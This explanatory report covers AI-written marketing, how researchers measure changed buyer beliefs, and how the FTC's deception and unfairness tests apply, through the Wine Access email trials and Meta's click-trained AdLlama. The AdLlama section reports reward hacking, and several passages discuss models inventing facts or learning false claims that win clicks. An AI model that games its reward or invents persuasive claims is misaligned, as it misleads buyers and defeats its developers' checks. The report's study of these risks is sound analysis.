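# AI-written marketing, buyers' beliefs and consumer-protection law

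## What counts as a changed belief and what counts as deception

AI-written marketing is sales text written by a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes replies to instructions. Companies use LLMs to write sales emails, advertisements, product descriptions and reviews, and to run chatbots that recommend products to shoppers. Buyers often do not know that a program wrote what they are reading, or that a seller paid for it. Researchers in psychology, marketing and computer science run experiments to test whether such text changes what people think and buy. Lawyers and regulators ask when it breaks consumer-protection law. In the US, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Researchers and lawyers mean different things by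 "deception".

An invented example helps to keep the meanings apart. A small online shop sells a blanket, the Aldermoor throw, for $80. The owner asks an LLM for a warm, persuasive description of "a wool throw" and puts the result on the product page unedited:

> The Aldermoor throw is pure merino wool. It's the cosiest thing you will ever put on a sofa, and it stays as warm after fifty washes as on the day it arrives, unlike cheaper throws. I've had mine for two winters and I still love it.

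The blanket is in fact 70% wool and 30% acrylic. Nobody at the shop has washed the blanket fifty times or compared it with a cheaper one. Neither the "I" nor the dog exists.

### Four kinds of belief

A buyer who reads the description may come to believe that the blanket contains only merino wool, a factual claim that a laboratory could test. Beliefs about quality are less clearly factual. The second sentence mixes a judgement with a factual claim, because "cosiest" is a matter of taste but warmth after fifty washes can be measured. The remark about cheaper throws concerns the alternatives, and it may contribute more to the sale than the praise does, since a buyer who believes it has a reason to stop looking. The last sentence affects what the buyer believes about who is speaking and why. A reader will probably think it was written by an owner who has used the blanket for two winters and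 has nothing to sell.

Text can change one kind of belief without changing another. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of experiments, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) describe a study in which conversations with an LLM weakened people's beliefs that eating meat is necessary or natural, but not their beliefs that it is nice or normal. They suggest that LLMs may be better at shifting justifications than tastes. One study about meat is weak evidence for a claim about shopping. If the pattern does carry over, the claims about wool and washes in the blanket description would affect buyers' beliefs much more than the word "cosiest" would.

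Marketing can lead someone to buy a product without changing their beliefs about it. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a review of field evidence, separates belief-based models, in which a message works by informing people, from preference-based models, in which it works some other way. In one experiment it covers, a South African lender randomly varied its mailings. The picture on the letter had a large effect on how many people took out a loan, though it gave them no information about the loan. A comparison with competitors had no such effect. The dog may work the same way, since a buyer can smile and order the blanket without believing anything new about it.

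### How researchers measure a change

The simplest way to measure a changed belief is to ask people the same question before and after they read a text, or to compare readers' answers with those of a group that read nothing. In one experiment that Noels and colleagues describe, 24.4% of people who had read nothing agreed with the thesis of a propaganda article, compared with 43.5% of those who had read a version by GPT-3, an early LLM. In the blanket example, researchers would ask people what share of the blanket is wool.

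Other studies measure stated preferences by asking readers which of two texts is more convincing, or how likely they are to buy. Noels and colleagues treat ratings of a text as a proxy for changed belief, because a reader can admire an argument and keep the old opinion. Stated intentions are a better measure but can still predict behavior poorly. In one series of experiments, readers rated messages that an LLM had tailored to their personalities as persuasive, but the effects on what they would pay or donate were smaller and less consistent.

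Clicks are popular with advertisers largely because they are plentiful and easy to collect. The click-through rate is the share of an ad's showings that end in a click. In *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), researchers ran four ads on the social network X to get users to follow certain accounts, and got 296 clicks from 28,582 showings, a rate of 1.04%. Changes to X's systems stopped them from counting follows for every ad. Since a user had to click before following, at most 1.04% of showings could have led to a follow. Clicks are also a noisy measure because people click carelessly, by mistake or to commit fraud, as *Internet Advertising* (2012) pointed out.

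A purchase costs the buyer money, so it is stronger evidence that something changed, though it doesn't show as well what changed. Someone may buy the Aldermoor throw because she now thinks it is pure wool, because she liked the dog, or because she needed a blanket and would have bought it anyway. Randomly assigning who sees the ads can account for purchases that would have happened anyway, but this can require a great many people. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a test with more than 1.5 million Yahoo users in which those assigned to see a retailer's ads bought 3% more than the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it.

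Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, also checked how much participants valued the product they chose. Participants picked an e-book and then chose between keeping it and taking $1 in cash. (In a pilot, $2 was too much because almost everyone took the money.) When a chatbot was instructed to push sponsored books, 61.2% of people picked one, compared with 22.4% of people who used ordinary search. Yet the share who kept their book ranged only from 30.3% to 38.7% across the groups, with no significant difference between any two. The persuasion changed which book people took but had no detectable effect on how much they valued it.

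The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points among people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, but barely changed among those who had used ordinary search. This second offer comes close to isolating a belief about the speaker, because the book was the same but the buyer's idea of why the chatbot recommended it had changed.

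Results like these can be reported in percentage points or as relative changes, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose 2 in 100 visitors buy the blanket after reading a plain description and 3 in 100 after reading the LLM's. That is a rise of 1 percentage point, but also a relative rise of 50%, which is the figure an agency selling the service will quote. Either way, 10,000 visitors yield 100 extra sales. At a click-through rate of 1.04%, a relative gain of 10% adds only about 0.1 percentage points. The e-book result is large on both measures, with a rise of 38.8 percentage points and a relative rise of 173%.

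DellaVigna and Gentzkow prefer a third measure, the persuasion rate. It estimates how many people a message changed, as a share of those who received it and were not already going to act:

*f* = 100 × (*y*T − *y*C) / (*e*T − *e*C) × 1 / (1 − *y*0)

The *y* terms are the shares who act in the treatment group (T), in the control group (C) and with no message at all (0). The *e* terms are the shares of each group that received the message. In their example, mailings raise turnout at an election by 1 point. If only 10% of the treatment group received one, and 80% of people were going to vote regardless, the rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. The same formula also gives 50% for the e-book figures, with the search group as the baseline. A 1-point effect and a 38.8-point effect can therefore both mean that the message persuaded half of the people who received it and would not otherwise have acted.

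### What the buyer may not know

Buyers may not know that a text is advertising, that AI wrote it, or that someone tuned or personalised it to persuade.

On the shop's own product page, anyone can see that the blanket description is advertising. When the same words appear in a "ten best blankets" article that the shop paid for, or in a chatbot's answer, the reader can no longer tell. A sponsorship label, a notice that someone paid for the recommendation, would fix this. The FTC has long objected to disguised selling. It acted against encyclopedia salesmen who misrepresented why they were at the door, even though customers learned the truth before paying. In a policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements, the FTC (2016) restated its general deception test for ads that pass as something else.

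An AI-origin label, a notice that AI made or altered the content, would not tell readers whether anyone had paid for it. Readers are bad at spotting AI authorship without a label. Noels and colleagues cite a study in which about 94% of people who read political messages by a GPT model thought a human had written them.

Tuning is even harder to notice, because a single text may show no trace of it. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) describe how developers can reward a model during training for persuasive output, use click-through rates as the feedback, and supply details about each reader so that different people get different arguments. Our shop could show the dog to dog owners and the fifty washes to parents of small children, and neither label would reveal this.

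Jones and Bergen also distinguish "rational" persuasion, which works openly through reasons and evidence, from "manipulation", which works covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. They define deception as manipulation through false beliefs. They leave intent out of the definition, partly because scholars dispute whether LLMs have intentions, and reserve "strategic deception" for output that becomes false when instructions or rewards favour falsehood. "Pure merino wool" would be non-strategic deception, since the owner typed only "wool" and the model added the rest. Under these definitions, covertly exploiting a reader's weaknesses is manipulation even if every sentence is true, but US law draws these distinctions differently.

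### The US test for deception

The FTC's Policy Statement on Deception (1983), a letter to Congress, treats a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decision about a product. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually misled, though a before-and-after survey of what buyers believe would be useful evidence.

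Claims can be express or implied. An express claim, such as "pure merino wool", states its meaning directly. To interpret an implied claim, the FTC looks at the whole advertisement, including which phrases appear next to each other. Listerine's label said "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just above a line mentioning colds and sore throats, and the FTC concluded that the maker had implied the mouthwash could cure or prevent them. If the meaning is not clear from the ad itself, the FTC turns to surveys, expert opinion or consumer testimony.

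Omissions are harder to judge. They are deceptive if they leave buyers with a false belief, but the FTC says that "Not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers." In one case, a dealer sold late-model used cars at close to list price without revealing how earlier users had treated them. The Commission found this deceptive because buyers at that price would assume the cars had not had hard use. In another, its staff complained that a firm selling unmarked craft goods in Alaska led shoppers to think that Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The Commission dismissed the complaint because nobody had produced evidence that shoppers assumed this.

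The FTC judges an ad by how reasonable consumers would understand it, so a seller isn't liable merely because a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" on a material point is enough, even if most consumers read the ad correctly. If an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would react, which matters for anyone who personalises text. The FTC also considers the net impression of the whole ad, so the shop could not count on small print reading "70% wool" to correct the opening sentence.

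Puffery is vague praise that ordinary buyers do not take seriously, and the FTC generally leaves it alone. But it rejected a puffery defense from a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle," because the phrase, alongside the seller's other exaggerated claims, added to the impression that this antenna was better than others.

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, meaning that they matter to buyers, and it usually presumes the same of claims about a product's safety, cost or central characteristics. In its advice to small businesses, it gives performance, features, safety, price and effectiveness as examples of material topics. When a claim's importance is less obvious, the FTC may need evidence that it matters to buyers, such as a reliable survey or higher prices for products with the feature than for comparable ones without it. If buyers prefer one thing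 to another, the FTC need not decide whether they have good reason to.

Under the FTC's policy statement on substantiation, advertisers and advertising agencies must also have a reasonable basis for any objective claim, express or implied, before they publish it. How much evidence they need depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. If the shop publishes the fifty-wash claim before testing it, the shop has broken the law even if a later wash test confirms the claim. However, the FTC says it would often be inappropriate to bring a case over a claim that has turned out to be true.

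A seller can be liable for deception without intending to mislead. Evidence of intent can help the FTC show what an ad conveyed or that the point was material, but lack of intent is not a defense. The shop owner is liable for the claim about the wool despite never meaning to lie. Having software choose the words is not a defense either. *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that, under the agency's proposed policy statement on AI, AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and hidden steering of their answers may itself be deceptive. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC withdrew restrictions on an AI writing tool but still wrote that those who use AI to violate the law should be held accountable.

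### Unfairness

Section 5 also bans unfair practices, which need not involve a false belief. An act is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC explained in 1980 that substantial injury usually means financial harm or a risk to health. Hurt feelings ordinarily do not count, but a small harm to a large number of people can qualify as substantial. The agency's examples of unfair conduct include withholding price or performance data that buyers need for comparison, and exerting undue influence on highly susceptible people, such as by promoting fraudulent cures to cancer patients.

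This is the more natural way to challenge text that is true but covertly tuned, though it covers few cases. A shopper who pays a little too much for a blanket after reading such text could have looked at other blankets, and the FTC normally expects people to do so. The case is stronger when the targeted buyers are less able to resist.

### The blanket description under the deception test

"Pure merino wool" is clearly deceptive because it is an express, false claim about the product's central characteristic. "Cosiest thing you will ever put on a sofa" is puffery. The claims about fifty washes and cheaper throws are objective, and the seller has no evidence for them, so they are deceptive even if true. "I've had mine for two winters" is a false claim of experience, and it is likely to matter to a buyer who wonders how the blanket wears. It would be just as false if written by a human copywriter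 who had never used the blanket.

Suppose the owner corrects the fibre content and cuts everything else except "cosiest". The page still doesn't disclose that an LLM wrote it. That omission is deceptive only if buyers assume a human wrote the page, as many probably do, and the assumption affects whether they buy the blanket. The argument is weak on the second condition because the blanket is equally warm whoever described it. The complaint about the Alaskan crafts had much the same weakness.

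There is evidence that people care about AI authorship in general. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust. Lower trust does not necessarily mean fewer purchases, however. In a study that Noels and colleagues cite, people who learned that advice came from an AI rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to follow it. By contrast, an early experiment on AI sales, recounted in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), found that disclosing that the seller was an AI cut purchase rates by over 79% in relative terms. Because that experiment tested disclosure of a seller's identity, it is a better guide to sales chatbots than to product pages.

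AI authorship could become material if the text is the product, as with a novel, or if a buyer relies on who is speaking, as with a supposed expert or a named sales assistant in a chat window. It could also become material if the seller raises the subject. If the shop adds "our weavers write every word on this site", it has made an express claim, which the FTC will presume is material. Buyers do seem to resent false denials of AI use. In *AI-washing* (2025), a company that falsely denied using AI got an average rating of 2.12, against 3.39 for one whose denial was honest.

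Legislatures can bypass the question by requiring AI-origin labels, as some US states do for certain advertising. EU and UK law apply their own tests. Under Section 5, the answer depends on evidence. It could change if a reliable survey showed that a good share of blanket buyers would shop elsewhere after learning that an LLM wrote the page, and the FTC would not need to decide whether those buyers were being sensible.

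## AI-written sales emails at a wine retailer

Wine Access, an online wine retailer, sends its subscribers two emails a day, each about a single bottle. Three salaried writers wrote these emails, spending about three hours on each. Between January 2024 and March 2025, Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, and Ariel Xu, a doctoral student there, ran three randomised trials to test whether an LLM could write the emails as well. According to Chicago Booth Review's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department*, the AI emails sold about as much wine as the writers' emails and cost far less to produce.

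### The three trials

In the first trial, 500 of about 27,500 subscribers received no newsletter for two weeks. The researchers randomly split the rest into three groups of 9,000. One group got newsletters by staff writers, another got newsletters by an LLM, and the third got LLM drafts edited by a person. The writers and the LLM worked from the same information about each wine, such as its vintage, grape, region and tasting notes. For the second and third trials, in autumn 2024 and early 2025, the researchers dropped the no-newsletter group and put about 8,000 customers in each of the other three.

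The researchers used two AI set-ups. Dubé (2025), in *Marketing Analytics in the Age of AI*, recalls that in December 2023 off-the-shelf ChatGPT was terrible at the task, producing clichés, poor grammar and invented facts. For the first two trials the researchers therefore trained an existing model further. They collected five years of the company's best-earning newsletters, along with the information the writers had worked from. This was too little text, so they used GPT-4 to generate many more examples and trained the model on both the real and synthetic newsletters. By the third trial they no longer needed a specially trained model, and gave Claude, Anthropic's LLM, a simple prompt and the facts about each wine.

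The trained model learned from emails that had sold well, so it would have picked up whatever made them sell, whether that was a good tasting note or an exaggeration.

### Any email, and who wrote it

Dubé projected the results of the first trial over a full year. Before paying any writers, the company would make a gross profit of about $3.7 million with no newsletter, $7.5 million with the staff's newsletter, $7.3 million with the AI's, and $7.1 million with the edited AI drafts. Nearly all of the gain comes from sending any newsletter. The AI's added about $3.6 million over sending nothing, or 95% of what the staff's added.

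This is less surprising than it sounds. Subscribers learn from a newsletter that a particular wine is on sale at a particular price, and they can click a button to buy it. A plain email with only the wine's name, price and score would serve the same purpose. No group received one, so the trials can't show how much the persuasive writing contributed, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The figure for customers who received no newsletter is also the least precise. If spending varies equally in both groups, an average of 500 people has about four times the random error of an average of 9,000. The gap in spending is so large that this hardly affects the direction of the result. The annual projection is less certain, because some customers may only have bought earlier what they would have bought later anyway.

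The differences between authors are much smaller. Dubé's projections, all relative to the staff-written newsletter, are as follows:

| Trial | AI used | Gross profit, AI | Gross profit, edited AI | Net of writing costs, AI | Net of writing costs, edited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Trained model | −$196,000 | −$393,000 | +$178,000 | −$144,000 |
| September–October 2024 | Trained model | −$254,000 | +$46,000 | +$120,000 | +$295,000 |
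| February–March 2025 | Claude | +$278,000 | +$315,000 | +$652,000 | +$564,000 |

In the first trial, Dubé could not reject the hypothesis that the AI and human newsletters were equally good, but this does not show that they were. The AI's shortfall was about 28 cents per customer every two weeks, and wine purchases vary so much from person to person that a real difference of that size would be easy to miss. Dubé had expected the edited drafts to do best because AI would make the writers more productive. The edited drafts came last in the first trial and first on gross profit in the other two, which looks more like chance than an effect of editing.

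Claude's emails may have been a real improvement on the staff's. Chicago Booth Review reports that they sold significantly more, with projected annual profits of roughly $5.5 million compared with about $5 million. Those figures cover only the wines featured in the newsletters, and would overstate the gain if Claude's emails drew some customers away from other wines. This is also one favourable result from three trials, each comparing two AI versions with the staff's emails. Repeating the Claude trial would be more useful than any further analysis of this one.

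### Cost

Wine Access could come out ahead by using AI even if the AI's emails were slightly worse than its staff's. When Dubé and Xu registered the second trial (*LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study*, 2024), they calculated that the writers would have to bring in $0.5328 more profit per customer every two weeks than the AI to be worth keeping. Across 27,000 customers and a full year, that is about $374,000, almost exactly what the three writers cost in salary and benefits. The writers' largest advantage over the AI, in the second trial, was about 36 cents, which is below that threshold.

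The estimated saving depends on which costs are counted. Dubé projected replacing writers who cost $375,000 with a software licence costing $1,000 or less. Chicago Booth Review puts the saving lower, at about 90% for the trained model and 83% for Claude, or 83% and 75% if a person edits the drafts. Even a 90% saving, about $338,000, would exceed the $254,000 in gross profit that the trained model lost in the second trial. Dubé and Xu concluded that the company could shrink its writing team.

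By the same arithmetic, a retailer with many more customers would do better to keep its human writers. Their salaries stay the same however many people read the email, while the total value of their 36-cent advantage grows with the number of subscribers. At 100,000 subscribers, it would be worth over $900,000 a year. Small sellers have the strongest financial reason to switch to AI, and they are probably also the least likely to employ anyone to check the copy.

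### Two opening lines

Chicago Booth Review printed the opening lines of two of the emails. Claude's began, "When a 99-point wine appears at $40, you pay attention." In theirs, the staff writers called Charles Smith's Motor City Kitty Syrah "one of the must-have red wines of the West Coast."

Claude's line contains two claims that anyone can check, that the wine costs $40 and that a critic gave it 99 points out of 100. "You pay attention" adds no factual claim. The price is material, and Wine Access would need to have the score on file for the right vintage, because critics rate each year's wine separately. Many readers would also take the line to mean that $40 is unusually cheap for a wine this good, so the company would need a basis for that comparison, such as the prices of other wines with similar scores.

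"Must-have" is puffery. The staff's line does include the producer, grape and region, but these facts mostly identify the wine. The line is legally safer than Claude's but gives the buyer less information. If the score is genuine, Claude's version is arguably the more honest kind of selling, because it offers a reason that a reader can verify, but if Claude had made the score up, the email would contain an express false claim about quality. The emails ran to between 200 and 600 words, and one sentence from each doesn't show how often either author made claims of this kind.

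### The fact-checker

Dubé and Xu (2023) registered the first Wine Access trial in *LLMs and e-mail marketing*. They planned for every group to have a human fact-checker, independent of the writing team, who would be expected to catch an invented score. They repeated the plan for the second trial and for the third, in *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II* (2025). A writer may also have checked the AI group's copy, since Chicago Booth Review's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* describes those newsletters as "composed by AI and reviewed by a writer".

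If the researchers followed the plan, the trials compared checked AI copy with checked human copy. The results would then suggest that AI emails can match the staff's sales without false claims, which is encouraging for a company that wants to obey the law. The trials don't show how often the LLM invented things, since the checker would have removed the errors before any customer saw them. They also don't show how unchecked AI copy would sell. It might well sell better, because false claims such as an invented 99-point score could persuade customers to buy.

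Checking also costs money. If both kinds of copy need the same amount of checking, the cost doesn't affect the comparison, but if the AI's drafts need more correction, paying for it uses up some of the saving. Fact-checking can also miss deception. Someone who properly confirms the 99 points and the $40 may still pass a misleading hint that the wine is a bargain.

### Customers who did not complain

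Wine Access apparently did not tell subscribers that AI had written some of the newsletters. No customer complained or asked about it, and employees outside the project did not seem to notice. Chicago Booth Review takes this as a sign that the AI had adopted the company's voice.

That is partly reasonable, since the emails evidently contained nothing strange enough to make people write in. But few people write to a retailer about how its marketing is written, and those who dislike an email can just delete it. Customers who were misled would not necessarily know, especially within two weeks, when some of the wine might still be unopened. They also could not object to AI authorship without knowing about it. To learn whether they would mind, the researchers would have had to tell a randomly chosen group that AI wrote the emails and compare its purchases with everyone else's.

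AI authorship might matter more in these emails than on an ordinary product page, because some subscribers may assume that the person recommending a bottle has tasted it. A lack of complaints doesn't show whether subscribers assume this, and it is no defense under the FTC's test.

### Larger trials with mixed results

A video game company has tested AI copy on far more people. *Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) covers three randomised experiments in which the company sent AI-revised, jointly written and personalised emails to more than a million users. AI revision raised open rates by up to 22% and click rates by up to 20%. These figures measure attention rather than spending, so they don't conflict with the Wine Access result. The effects on long-term customer retention varied.

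Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, followed shoppers through to purchase at a large cross-border retail platform. Three of their seven experiments tested marketing text:

- AI-written product descriptions, placed above any existing human ones, raised sales by 2.1% among 4.8 million shoppers. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, of about 0.4% to 3.7%.
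- AI-written push messages, the notifications that an app sends to a phone, raised clicks by 3.1% and the share of people who bought something by 3.0%. The estimated rise in sales was 1.6%, but the interval runs from about −5% to 8%. Only around 40% of the treatment group actually received AI messages, which probably diluted the effect.
- AI-rewritten titles for Google ads did worse than the sellers' originals. Views fell by 7.7% and clicks by 10.3%. Sales fell by 4.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

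The researchers suggest that the ad titles failed because nobody had trained the model for advertising, and it dropped phrases that attract shoppers. In their example, it removed "New Arrival" from the title of a pair of sunglasses and added "Polycarbonate Frame", a material the seller's title had not mentioned. This new factual claim may be true, but somebody needs to have checked it.

The effect of AI writing on sales seems to depend more on what it replaced than on how well the AI wrote, with the big gains going to sellers who had little or no copy. Among English-speaking shoppers, AI descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products whose original description was missing or shorter than 50 words, and had no detectable effect for the rest. Similarly, the platform's sales chatbot increased sales by 16.3% compared with an automatic reply that no help was available, but its 3.7% lead over human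 agents was not statistically significant. Wine Access already had three professional writers, so a tie between AI and human emails is about what one would expect.

Fang and colleagues also looked for signs that AI text had misled people into buying. Return rates fell by 3.9% in relative terms with the AI descriptions and by 11.4% with the push messages, while ratings did not change significantly. Lower return rates are better evidence than a lack of complaints, because returning a product takes effort and buyers do it after seeing the product. They are still imperfect evidence, because buyers in the description experiment spent about $12 on average, and many people would keep a disappointing purchase at that price. The researchers could not separate the effect of better information from that of more persuasive wording. Two of them had worked as consultants for the platform, and a third was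 its employee. Their headline estimate of about $5 in extra sales per consumer per year leaves out the failed ad titles.

Fact-checking is much harder for the push messages. Staff had previously written a few dozen a month, and the control group saw roughly 2,000 different messages in all, while the AI produced nearly 2.7 million. A person could read every Wine Access newsletter before it went out, but reading the platform's 2.7 million messages at ten seconds each would take one person more than three and a half years of full-time work. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025), on an experiment at the online marketplace Mercari, argues that AI-written titles are now reliable enough to need only limited human oversight. This may be right for a title that only names a product. A message that mentions a price, a material or a critic's score needs to be checked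 against the seller's records, and only software could do that at this volume.

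## Facebook ad text trained to win clicks

The model that Dubé and Xu trained for Wine Access imitated emails that had sold well. Meta, which owns Facebook, instead trained an LLM called AdLlama directly on what made people click. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and a ten-week test. Advertisers with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view than those with an earlier Meta model. All the researchers worked for Meta at the time of the study.

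AdLlama was built into Text Generation, a feature of the software businesses use to set up ads on Facebook. An advertiser types some text, such as an invitation to visit a bookstore, and the model suggests rewrites. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, or ask for more, and can run up to five versions at once. Facebook then favours the versions that perform best.

Meta trained the feature's first model, released in November 2023, to imitate a larger LLM's rewrites of existing ads, which followed instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". Meta also trained a second version on rewrites by paid human writers, because the LLM's rewrites, though more creative, more often contained invented facts. Neither version was trained on data about which ads people clicked. AdLlama is the second version, trained further on the results of past ads.

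### Turning clicks into a score

Long before the feature existed, advertisers were testing several of their own texts for the same ad. This gave Meta many ads with the same image, title and target audience but different main text. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each. They paired texts from the same ad and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as better, which produced about 7 million pairs of human-written texts.

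Pairing matters because a restaurant's ad and an estate agent's ad get different click-through rates for reasons unrelated to wording. But it doesn't remove every other influence, because Facebook was already choosing which version to show while these ads ran, so two versions may have reached somewhat different people. Chance also largely determines which version does better in many pairs. If a text's true click-through rate is 3%, chance will typically move the rate measured over 2,000 views by about 0.4 percentage points, which is probably more than most wording changes do.

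The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a second model whose only job is to score ad text. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first text will get the higher click-through rate:

P(*y*1 beats *y*2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*1 − *r*2))

Here *r*1 and *r*2 are the scores of texts *y*1 and *y*2. Suppose the shop from the earlier example tries two ads for its blanket, and the one that mentions "pure merino wool" scores 0.3 higher than the one that only calls the blanket warm. The formula gives the wool ad a 57% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores until the texts that actually won get high probabilities. The researchers also tried a model that predicts each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at telling similar texts apart.

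The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin is small, but no model can predict results that were due to luck. A scorer that is only slightly better than guessing can still be useful if an LLM learns from its scores on a very large number of texts.

### Why clicks and not purchases

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for what advertisers really want, usually purchases. They used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. If 3% of viewers click on an ad and 2% of those who click buy something, a text with 2,000 views will get about 60 clicks and one purchase. Sixty clicks give a rough measure of how good a text is, but the difference between one purchase and two is too small to show which of two texts is better.

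Training on clicks doesn't account for what happens after the click. An ad that seemed to offer a free blanket would get a high score from the reward model because it would attract plenty of clicks, even though most of those visitors would leave at the checkout.

### Turning the score into better-scoring text

In the last stage, the LLM writes a version of an advertiser's text, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the LLM to make high-scoring text more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and it repeats many times over a collection of about 5.5 million human-written texts. The LLM learns to maximise the average value of:

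*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL(*π*, *π*ref) − *α* × length(*y*)

The advertiser's original text is *x*, the rewrite is *y*, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for the rewrite. Without the other two terms, the LLM would learn to write whatever scored highest.

The second term penalises the LLM in training, *π*, for drifting from a reference model, *π*ref, which is normally the LLM as it was before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they give to possible texts. It is zero when they are identical, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to text that the old one would rarely have written. The penalty is useful because the old model already wrote readable ads, and because the reward model's scores are least reliable for text unlike its training data. A larger *β* keeps the new model closer to the old one.

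The third term penalises length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers added it because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Suppose one rewrite scores 1.0 before this penalty and another scores 1.3 but is 40 tokens longer. If *α* is 0.01, the extra length lowers the second rewrite's score by a further 0.4, so the shorter one ends up with the higher score.

Even with both penalties, the scores kept rising after the writing had begun to deteriorate, with some of the text becoming repetitive or irrelevant. The model had started to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. The researchers used another reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human ratings to choose a saved version from before this happened.

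Those checks are good at catching text that reads badly but much less likely to catch a fluent false claim, and no term in the objective penalises one. The reward model scores an ad's words without any record of the product, so "pure merino wool" gets the same score whether the blanket is 100% wool or 70%. The drift penalty protects against false claims only indirectly, by keeping AdLlama close to a model that was itself trained partly on examples containing invented facts.

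### The test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 17,217 US advertisers AdLlama and another 17,632 the second imitation model. Together, the advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The researchers counted views and clicks in Facebook's mobile feed for ads meant to prompt an immediate action, such as a click, a purchase or a donation.

After adjustment for differences between advertisers, such as their industry, budget and past click-through rates, the click-through rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the imitation model, a relative rise of 6.7%. The p-value was 0.0296, meaning that if the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for the relative rise. Without adjustment, the rates were 3.44% and 3.04%, a relative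 rise of 13%. AdLlama very probably won more clicks, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

Suppose the blanket shop's ads have a 3% click-through rate, and AdLlama raises that rate by 6.7%. A thousand views would bring 30 clicks with the old model and about 32 with AdLlama, a difference the owner would never notice. Over a million views, AdLlama would bring about 2,000 more clicks, and if 2% of those visitors buy, the shop would sell about 40 more blankets.

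That assumes the extra visitors are as keen to buy as the others, but people who click only because of sharper wording could well be less interested in blankets. Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they did not report purchases or revenue.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (an average of 19.9 each, compared with 16.8), but not significantly more ads. The researchers take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. This is decent evidence, since the training rewarded clicks and took no account of which suggestions advertisers would accept. But Facebook favours the best-performing version of each ad, so advertisers who supply more versions give it more to choose from, and some of the 6.7% gain may come from having more text rather than better text. However, the figures also include ads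 whose creators ignored the suggestions, which would make AdLlama's effect look smaller than it was.

### What the comparison leaves out

Every advertiser in the test had an AI writing tool, so the result shows that training on clicks beat training on imitation, but not that either model beat human advertisers. A third group without the tool would have settled that question. The gap matters because the AI-rewritten ad titles that Fang and colleagues tested did worse than the sellers' own. Unlike their model, AdLlama was trained for advertising, so it would probably have done better.

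The researchers did not ask readers what they believed, so a click from someone who now thinks the blanket is pure wool looks the same in Meta's data as a click from someone who was just curious.

The researchers also did not report whether the ads were true. Their list of limitations covers creativity, following an advertiser's instructions about tone, and the variety of ads on the platform, but not accuracy. Other experiments have found that training a model to sell can make it less truthful, and Meta's test doesn't show whether that happened here. Meta could find out fairly easily by taking a few hundred rewrites from each model and having people count the factual claims that were missing from the advertiser's original. A higher count for AdLlama would show that advertisers had more to check, though it would not prove that the model was inventing things.

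### Ad writing since AdLlama

Meta built AdLlama on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model that was small even then, so its 6.7% gain is a poor guide to what a current model could achieve. AdLlama also learned from a single batch of past ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training, so that a model could keep up with trends and try formats that no advertiser had used. Such a model could also learn, without human direction, which unsupported claims attract clicks.

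Large platforms have since been automating more of the advertiser's work. In May 2025 Google announced AI Max, a setting for search ads that can write headlines and descriptions from an advertiser's website and existing ads. Advertisers can remove lines they dislike but do not have to approve each one before it runs. The following month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta aimed to automate ads completely by the end of 2026. A business would supply a picture of the product and a budget, and Meta's AI would produce the text, images and video and decide who saw them.

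### Who is liable for a misleading claim

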